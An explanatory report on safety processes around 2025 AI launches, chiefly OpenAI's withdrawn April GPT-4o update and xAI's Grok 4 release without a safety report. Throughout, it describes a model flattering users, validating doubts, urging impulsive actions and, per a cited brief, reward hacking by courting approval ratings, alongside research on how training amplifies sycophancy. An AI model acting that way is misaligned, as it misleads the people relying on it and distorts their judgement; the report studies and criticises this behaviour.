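# Commercial pressure and safety warnings in the AI model launches of 2025

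## What happens before an AI model is released, and what had companies promised?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. They power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The company that builds a model usually also tests it, decides when it is ready, and writes most of what the public learns about its risks. In 2025 several companies released models despite doubts among their own staff, after short testing, or without a public safety report. Two cases matter most here. In April OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, although some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 without publishing an account of its safety tests.

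These events may show that the incentive to launch is systematically stronger than the checks, or that the companies made process mistakes they can correct. Both interpretations depend on what happened to the safety signals, meaning any evidence before release that a model may behave harmfully, from a failed test to a tester's unease. Following those signals requires knowing which checks existed, who could stop a launch, and what the companies had promised governments.

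### From trained model to launch decision

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's review process for ChatGPT models as it stood in spring 2025. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. OpenAI published the post-mortem on 2 May, a week after the GPT-4o update. Other companies may order the steps differently.

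A pre-trained base model can continue a piece of text but has had little preparation to act as an assistant. Post-training provides that preparation. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores may reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, popular with users, or in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI chooses the signals and their weights, and these choices shape the model's behaviour. To update an existing model, staff often try many small changes separately and then combine them into one candidate, which needs its own review because nobody has yet seen how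 the model behaves with all the changes together.

Researchers call this general approach prosaic alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended with today's training and testing methods, without a new theory of intelligence. Its best-known difficulty is that a computer has to be able to calculate the reward signal, and what people want from an assistant is hard to reduce to a score. Testing after training exists partly to catch differences between the behavior that was rewarded and the behavior people want.

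The review begins with offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of prompts before real users see it. OpenAI used them to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and treated the results as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Such tests are easy to repeat and make it possible to compare two versions, but they can only detect what someone thought to include.

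Expert testing covers some of that gap. Staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the candidate model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. OpenAI informally calls this a "vibe check" and acknowledges that it is partly a matter of judgement and taste. The testers' opinions are harder to compare with a threshold than test scores are.

Safety evaluations check whether a model meets a minimum standard. In spring 2025 OpenAI described these as "blocking", meaning a failure could delay a release, and said they dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with an attack. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health, but its account does not make clear whether a poor result would have stopped a launch. It used tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track progress than to block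 releases. Models that might be among the most capable available, known as frontier models, got two further checks. One tested for the ability to cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the other, called red teaming, people inside and outside the company attacked the model to see whether its safeguards held and to find risks that nobody had listed.

Once a candidate model had passed its safety checks and looked like an improvement, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, which gave some users the new version and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. Staff looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. An A/B test is the first step to involve real users, and it measures whether they like the model, which does not establish whether the model is good for them.

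OpenAI called only the safety evaluations among these stages "blocking". Offline scores, expert opinion and user reactions informed the launch decision, but the company had no formal rule that concerns about a model's personality or tone had to be resolved before launch. It announced such a rule only after the GPT-4o update had gone wrong.

The last step is the launch decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version dated 15 April, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results for models within the framework's scope and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the go/no-go decision and may do so without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) had already given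 that committee and the full board authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

It is doubtful that much of this process applied to a change in a chatbot's manner. The Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, but it covers incremental updates only where capabilities rise unexpectedly. It also focuses on harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion as a category, leaving that risk to the Model Spec, usage policies and investigations of misuse. A model that flatters its users could pass every test in this framework. Offline evaluations, expert testing and the A/B test were most likely to catch the flattery, but no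 rule required OpenAI to stop a launch because of a bad result in any of them.

### Rules in advance and reports afterwards

A safety framework, one of two kinds of document that recur in the disputes of 2025, is a company's published statement of which risks it tests for and what must be in place before release. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists features the frameworks share, including tests that try to draw out a model's full capabilities, a schedule for running them, and conditions for halting development or deployment when the safeguards are too weak.

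A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the public report on one model's safety tests and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), its cards cover safety evaluations, limits on performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A card lets outsiders check whether a company followed its safety framework for a particular release.

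Even before 2025, system cards sometimes came out after the model. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024, but the company's own list dates the system card to August, about three months later. That gap is evidence against treating the late reports of spring 2025 as a sudden break with good practice.

The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying whenever it makes a major deployment, with redactions where necessary to protect safety or intellectual property. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the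 rival.

### What the companies had promised governments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. The fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), includes a promise of internal and external security testing before release. The full text, reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, adds a promise to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to include the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

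The companies limited the promises to models "within scope", meaning those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" refers to July 2023, most major models of 2025 exceed the frontier and need a report. If it refers to the time of each release, only a model more powerful than every rival on the market needs one, and a company could release a strong second-best model without a report and still keep its word. The text also sets no deadline for publication. It is therefore hard to call a report that appears three weeks after launch a plain breach of the 2023 wording, though the delay may defeat much of the report's purpose because people are already using the model.

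The Associated Press noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, PBS, 2023).

The British and South Korean governments announced the next set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government published them that day as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Nolan noted in the Fortune article *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) that xAI had not joined the White House commitments.

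The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is broader in some ways and vaguer in others. In paragraph I the signatories undertook to "assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems" at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system", and to consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". The strongest commitment, in paragraph IV, is not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep the risks below thresholds set in advance. In paragraph VII they promised to be open with the public about all this, except where doing so would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. In paragraph VIII they agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks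 of their models.

The words "if at all" mean that a company may involve no outsiders, but it breaks the promise if it doesn't tell the public whether it did. The campaign group PauseAI based its complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro on this paragraph. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* alleges that Google would not say whether governments had taken part in testing, even when reporters asked.

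The Seoul commitments also cover models that the White House wording might miss, because they define frontier AI as systems that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Signatories affirmed a general commitment to report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses publicly, but they did not repeat the 2023 promise to publish a report with specified contents for each significant release. One can fairly argue that Grok 4's launch went against xAI's Seoul promises on transparency, but xAI had never signed the clearer 2023 promise to publish a report on every new model in scope.

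The one firm deadline was for safety frameworks, which each signatory was to publish by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI among the signatories without a published framework.

### Three failures that need different evidence

Critics of the 2025 releases easily confuse three problems that can occur before a launch: overridden warnings, tests cut short, and unpublished test results.

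A company overrides a warning when someone raises a safety concern, the decision-makers know about it, and they launch anyway. Proving this requires evidence from inside the company of who raised what, when, and how the decision-makers weighed it. A model's bad behaviour after launch is not enough, since perhaps nobody noticed it beforehand. For GPT-4o the evidence is strong on this point because OpenAI itself acknowledged that testers had doubts and that it chose to proceed, although it also chose which details to disclose.

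A test is cut short when a planned check does not run in full, or ends too early to find what it was looking for. The evidence for this is the testing timetable and which checkpoint the testers had, since a version saved earlier in training may differ from the one that users receive. Outsiders mostly depend on staff testimony. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI employees lacked the time to complete tests properly. A quick test may still be complete, because the Preparedness Framework deliberately favours automated evaluations that can keep pace with frequent releases, backed by periodic deeper studies. The evidence that a test was cut short is much stronger if someone can name the work that the company left out.

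A missing report is the easiest failure to establish, because anyone can compare a model's launch date with the date of its system card. It also reveals the least about what happened inside the company. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded to criticism of Grok 4 by saying that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", as Nolan reported, but he gave no results. If he is right, xAI tested the model and did not publish the results, which is a different fault from not testing. The missing report also hides the other two failures, because without it outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were adequate or whether anyone objected to the results.

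### Releases in 2025

- **February:** OpenAI offers deep research, a ChatGPT research tool, to a limited group and promises a system card before it widens access.
- **25 March:** Google opens Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to the public; its model card follows on 16 April, by PauseAI's timeline.
- **24–25 April:** OpenAI rolls out the GPT-4o update and begins a full rollback on 28 April.
- **July:** xAI releases Grok 4 without a system card.

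## Why did OpenAI release the April 2025 GPT-4o update after testers said it felt off?

OpenAI released the update because users in its A/B test liked it, and whoever made the decision gave that result more weight than the doubts of staff who had spent time talking to the model. The company and its employees agree on this but differ on how clear the doubts were. If testers only vaguely sensed that something was wrong, OpenAI discounted a weak signal, but if they had named the problem, it overrode a specific warning about a behaviour that its own rules told the model to avoid.

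Most of the evidence comes from two accounts. The first is OpenAI's post-mortem, published on 2 May, which names no individuals. The second, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), appeared in November and reports a New York Times investigation for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

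### How one candidate became the favourite

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They wanted a model that was better at science, coding and less measurable traits such as intuition, and they were also working on its memory. OpenAI kept the handful of versions that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

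HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for the "vibe check". In OpenAI's description of its process, expert testing comes before the A/B test, but the company did not say when its testers tried this model. If the Times has the sequence right, the testers were objecting to a version that had already won the A/B test. The order may have mattered, because an objection at that stage has to be strong enough to reverse a result, whereas the same objection a few weeks earlier might have taken HH off the shortlist.

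OpenAI also had reasons to watch for flattery before anyone tried HH. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and the company acknowledged in its post-mortem that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". In March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this put the new behaviour "on our radar". The emails concerned earlier versions, and nobody has reported that the people judging HH connected the two. Even so, they suggest that the company could have anticipated excessive validation as a fault.

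### What did the testers tell the company?

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction of A/B users | They seemed to like the model | They preferred HH and came back to it more (four employees) |
| Reaction of expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly off"; some were more concerned about tone and style | The Model Behavior team said HH felt off (one member of the team) |
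| Sycophancy | Nobody "explicitly flagged" it in hands-on testing | The team created a Slack channel to discuss it (three employees) |
| Reason for launching | Positive signals from users who tried the model | Performance metrics won over the vibe check (the reporters' summary, without a named source) |

The accounts conflict only on sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the team thought HH was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. This is the most important detail in their account because it effectively describes sycophancy, but it also has the least visible support. The reporters attribute the statement that HH felt off to one team member, and it is unclear from their wording whether the same person supplied this detail.

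Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI's denial covers only explicit flags raised during hands-on testing, and a team can discuss a problem on Slack, the company's internal chat, without recording it as a test finding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also don't say when the team opened the Slack channel. They mention it just before describing the launch decision, which implies that HH prompted it, but the channel could have been about flattery in GPT-4o generally, which would also fit OpenAI's remark about long-running discussions.

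Both accounts have weaknesses. The employees spoke after the public had already mocked the model as a flatterer, and a tester who said in April that HH "felt off" could easily misremember having explained why. OpenAI wrote its account within days, when memories were fresh and the messages were at hand, but it had an interest in playing down the warning. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter explanation OpenAI had published earlier that week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers.

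It seems more likely than not that some testers had recognised the flattery. Three employees say the channel existed, and even the complaint that OpenAI does acknowledge, about tone and style, is consistent with this, because users would first notice sycophancy as an overly admiring tone. The messages would settle the question, but nobody has published them.

Some later retellings claim more than the evidence supports. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the Times investigation, states that the Model Behavior team "warned against the release" and that management approved it to prioritise engagement. In the investigation itself, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team disliked HH, but not that it asked anyone to stop the launch or that a manager gave engagement as the reason for going ahead.

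Even by its own milder account, OpenAI overrode a warning. The company wrote that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The concern had reached the people making the decision, and they launched anyway. The other two failures mostly don't apply here. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI cut short a planned test of HH, and it had no sycophancy test to cut short. It also didn't withhold a promised system card, since it published those for big new launches and treated this as a minor update.

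Whether the testers' warning was vague or specific matters more for deciding what OpenAI should change than for judging its decision to release the update. A company that receives a vague warning needs a way to turn unease into a question that staff can answer. If the warning was specific, OpenAI already had that question, and someone could have checked it in an afternoon by giving HH and the existing model the same bad business plans and comparing the replies.

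### Why the numbers counted for more

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) offers the most sympathetic explanation. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release. Nearly all of them looked good for this model. He argues that researchers and engineers make their careers by improving measurable scores, so they trust measurements over gut feelings and can come to believe that a large set of measurements covers everything. Odd behaviour is also common in new models and hard to pin down, so a tester who senses it may reasonably wonder whether the fault is in the model or in their own impression.

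Willison (2025), a software developer's commentary on the post-mortem, more bluntly calls it the "biggest miss" that OpenAI put the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the vibe checks. A vibe check adds information only when the testers disagree with the other tests, so if the company sets the testers' opinion aside whenever those tests look good, the vibe check can never change a decision.

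In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, proposes giving expert testers a collective veto. If they said a model seemed wrong, someone would have to persuade them before the company could release it, and the company would at least have to understand what was bothering them. He wrote that OpenAI had "ignored" experts who "raised the alarm". This claim was stronger than anything OpenAI had admitted, and he made it six months before the Times found evidence for it.

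Whether testers should have a veto depends partly on how often they had been uneasy about earlier candidates that turned out fine, which OpenAI has not published. If they complained about every second update, discounting one more complaint was an understandable mistake, and a strict veto would hold up many harmless releases. If they rarely complained, the company ignored a strong signal. Mowshowitz's weaker demand, that OpenAI find out why testers are uneasy before it launches, is reasonable in both cases, because an investigation would only delay the launch and this update had no known deadline.

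OpenAI probably had more options than the two it described, deploying the update or withholding it. HH was one of a handful of candidates that had passed the intelligence and safety tests, so the company could have asked Model Behavior to look at the runner-up. It could have extended the A/B test, or asked its participants whether the model was too flattering. It could also have rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, as it did on the first Sunday after the launch. None of these was certain to work. The runner-up may have been just as sycophantic, and the new prompt only reduced the problem. But each would have been much less disruptive than a public withdrawal.

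### Return rates and the pressure to grow

OpenAI was not racing a competitor in this case. Neither account mentions a rival launch that it had to match or a release date that it had promised. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show changes to GPT-4o on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April, a steady routine of small improvements. Neowin's launch-day report, *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), records that the new version was available only in ChatGPT, not yet to developers for use in their own products, and that OpenAI shared no new benchmark scores. A company trying to upstage a rival would normally want wide availability, including to developers, and new benchmark scores to show. OpenAI later explained that it had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and so had not announced it proactively, although Altman did post about it on X.

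Commercial pressure influenced the release through the way OpenAI measured success. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had come to OpenAI in 2022 from consumer technology companies, and in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told the Times that this was controversial. Colleagues were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was, and they asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

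OpenAI's account is less direct than the four employees' but compatible with it. The company said it launched the update because of positive signals from users in its A/B tests, which track usage as well as ratings. It did not say which signals were positive. Only the four employees said that users were also more likely to return daily with HH.

Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back ...". This is a fair argument for many products, but people also return to something that flatters them, and the return rate does not distinguish between these motives. In autumn 2024, OpenAI researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it for a month. Those who used it most had the worst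 mental and social outcomes on average. The finding does not show that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more, but it should have made OpenAI hesitate to treat more frequent use as a clear improvement.

Lambert disputes that user retention drove any of this. After talking to leading people who train model behaviour at several AI laboratories, he reports that retention "isn't remotely on their radar" and that they worry far more about making a model properly permissive on sensitive topics. He also points out that heavier use raises OpenAI's costs, so it does not necessarily increase profit. Many respected people in his circles believed that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. Lambert thinks they mistook a training and evaluation error for malice.

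His testimony and the Times account can both be true because they concern different people. Staff who train a model may never think about retention. But training produces several candidates with somewhat different personalities, and the product team chooses which one to release to everyone partly by how often users return to it. This process can select a flattering chatbot even if nobody intends to make one.

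This selection can shape a model only to a limited extent. According to the LessWrong post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a test that accepts or rejects one proposed update supplies a single bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking the best of *n* candidates supplies at most log₂ *n* bits, or three bits for eight candidates. That is far too little to create elaborate flattery from scratch, and the post expressed doubt that such tests had played a major role in shaping models up to then. But HH's flattery came from training that gave too much weight to users' approval, so three bits were more than enough for the A/B test to favor a candidate that already had the trait.

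The evidence supports a fairly modest claim about commercial pressure: OpenAI judged updates by return rates and user approval, HH did well on both, and the testers had no comparable evidence against it. No one has produced a message from April in which a manager tells staff to ship HH for the sake of growth. The "Code Orange" memo, which set an explicit target for daily users, dates from October, six months later, so it cannot explain this decision.

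OpenAI had relied on user preference before. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that it had found, through experiments and qualitative feedback, that people tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not yet say exactly how the responses differed. By April 2025 the company had been releasing changes on roughly this basis for months, which may be why a good A/B result seemed sufficient.

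### From release to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Its release note described "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". This may well be the eagerness to keep the conversation going that Model Behavior had described. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

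Users began complaining almost at once, and over the weekend they posted examples of the chatbot's relentless positivity on social media, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. It told people that they were geniuses. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Altman soon conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively, and promised a fix, The Decoder reported.

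By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the old instructions, which told the model to adapt to the user's "tone and preference". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, initially blamed those instructions. He wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now "found an antidote". The new prompt did not fully fix the problem, and on Monday 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which also had a flattery problem. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

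The same Monday, the ChatGPT teams met in a hastily arranged war room at the San Francisco headquarters to find out what had gone wrong. "We need to solve it frickin' quickly," Turley remembered thinking.

The A/B test may have been accurate despite the backlash. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who hated HH as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and nobody has reported that the average user disliked it or used it less. Lambert wonders whether the new model was a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. If so, the test correctly measured the average user's preference, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat that preference as sufficient grounds for a release. A larger or longer test of the same kind would not have corrected that mistake.

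### "The wrong call"

OpenAI wrote that launching the update had been "the wrong call". It said the testers' assessments "were hinting at something important" and that it should have paid closer attention.

One can defend how OpenAI responded to the fault without defending the launch. The company noticed the fault within about three days, softened it the same night and removed the model by Tuesday. It then published an account of its internal process that was unusually detailed for the industry and disclosed the testers' doubts, which outsiders might never have discovered otherwise. Willison compared the account to a good post-mortem of a computer outage, and Lambert thought OpenAI had handled the response very well. The company also argued more generally that no set of tests can predict every problem, and that for subtle changes in tone "real-world use helps us spot problems". On this view,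 it is acceptable to release a model quickly as long as the company can also withdraw it quickly.

The argument is strongest for faults that nobody could have found in advance, but some of OpenAI's own testers had noticed that something was wrong before the public release. The release then embarrassed the company enough to make it act on the problem.

Rolling back a chatbot update also undoes less than rolling back most software. OpenAI could restore the old model, but it could not take back advice that people had already received and perhaps followed. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week then. OpenAI has not said how many of them talked to HH, but even a fault in a small fraction of conversations could have reached many people over a long weekend. Those users had not volunteered to test the update, and many would not have known that the model had changed.

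OpenAI also corrected the problem quickly partly through luck. HH's flattery was so crude that users shared it as a joke, and the jokes reached OpenAI within a day or two. If the model had agreed with users only a little too readily, and more tactfully, its return rates would have been just as high and no one would have had a reason to complain.

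## Why did the test results look good when the model had become worse?

Most of OpenAI's tests measured things that had not become worse. HH may well have been better than its predecessor at science and coding, and coding tests do not measure flattery. The model's manner did affect the A/B test, but flattery improved HH's results because the test measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used in part to train the model.

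### How several improvements added up to flattery

The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had a good reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But ratings can also favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

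The post-mortem's explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. The post-mortem did not give the weights or explain what the primary signal measured. It also did not include results from retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would show how much that change contributed.

An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose that a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan, and that training scores each possible answer as follows:

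total reward = primary score + *w* × user approval

Here *w* is the weight the company gives to approval. An honest answer has a primary score of 1.0 and an approval score of 0.2, while a flattering answer has scores of 0.7 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval (*w*) | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.97 | honesty |
| 0.43 | 1.09 | 1.09 | neither |
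| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.24 | flattery |

The honest answer is 0.3 higher than the flattering one on the primary score and 0.7 lower on approval, so the flattering answer earns more reward once the approval weight *w* exceeds 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Below that point, adding approval to the reward does no visible damage.

Changes that look harmless one at a time can also do harm together in this way. Suppose three changes each raise *w* by 0.15, starting from 0. With one or two of them, the honest answer still scores higher. With all three, *w* is 0.45, and the flattering answer scores 1.105 to the honest answer's 1.09. Engineers who tested each change alone would have been right to report no problem. The flattering answer can also come out ahead if *w* stays at 0.3 while other changes reduce the weight on the primary score from 1 to 0.6. It then scores 0.69 to the honest answer's 0.66, because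 the ranking depends only on the ratio between the two weights. OpenAI's description of a weakened primary signal fits either case.

Real training changes the probability of each answer and does not switch abruptly from one answer to the other. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a standard idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In it, training multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(β*r*), then rescales the results to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly training favours answers with higher rewards. Suppose that the model in the invented example starts by giving each answer half the time, and that β is 10. At *w* = 0.3, the share of flattering answers falls to 29%. At *w* = 0.6, where the flattering answer's reward is higher by 0.12, the share rises to 77%. If β is 50, the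 same gap raises the share above 99%, so a small difference in reward can produce a model that flatters almost everyone.

Shapira and colleagues proved that, under gentle training, a model agrees more with users' false beliefs when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections. To measure how often they do, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement scored higher and less common on the rest.

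Those reward models were not OpenAI's, and factual errors are easier to score than bad business plans. Still, the result suggests one reason broad test scores can mislead. The same training can make a model more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority, so its average score may improve.

Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, said on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which quotes her, classifies the episode as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If OpenAI's account is right, the company gave approval more weight relative to everything else, and flattery is one of the most obvious ways to get approval. The term "reward hacking" fits, although it can suggest that the model found an obscure loophole.

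### What the tests left out

OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The company had research projects on related problems, such as mirroring (a model's imitation of the user) and emotional reliance, but had not made them part of that process. Its offline evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but it later conceded that they had not been broad or deep enough to catch the sycophancy.

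Suitable tests had existed for about eighteen months. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematical problems. They then repeated the request with an added sentence saying, for example, that the user liked the text or had written it. The text had not changed, so more positive feedback indicated sycophancy. All five assistants adjusted their feedback to what the user had said. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, published the data and code. Nobody knows whether this test would have distinguished HH from the previous GPT-4o, but it measured the kind of praise that users soon complained about.

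The A/B test had a different weakness. In the invented example, raising *w* from 0.3 to 0.6 moves the favoured answer's approval score from 0.2 to 0.9 and its primary score from 1.0 to 0.7. A company that looks only at approval will see a large improvement. If the test participants and the users whose thumbs data went into the training both tend to like flattery, the A/B result repeats the error in the training data, and the company mistakes it for independent confirmation. This can happen even if the two groups are different people, and OpenAI has not suggested that they were the same.

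Asking users in the A/B test directly about flattery might have revealed the fault. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked participants to rate chatbots on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. They rated the highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on these traits than the less sycophantic ones, a very large difference for a study of this type. However, those chatbots were chosen for their contrast, and the difference between two successive versions of GPT-4o may have been harder to notice.

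### Do people prefer flattering answers?

The explanation depends on users liking flattery enough for it to affect their ratings. The evidence supports this for personal advice, although how much users prefer flattery depends heavily on what it is compared with.

Sharma and colleagues (2023) also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had marked the one they preferred. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and used the labels to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

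The researchers then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the error. They tested the preference model Anthropic had used for Claude 2, a program that learns from human choices to predict which answer people will like and then supplies a reward signal. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Human judges also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Unlike ChatGPT users who press the thumbs buttons, these judges were not rating replies to their own mistakes.

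Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a person who writes a prompt containing a misconception often shares it, and so may reward an answer for agreeing. If they are right, training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should make a model more sycophantic than training on ratings by independent judges, but they have not tested this.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that were closer to the situation of a ChatGPT user seeking advice. In one, 804 people each imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant was randomly given a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In another experiment, 800 people each described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with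 GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions made the model treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. But it made their judgement worse. In the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. An A/B test that recorded ratings and return visits would have measured only the apparent benefits.

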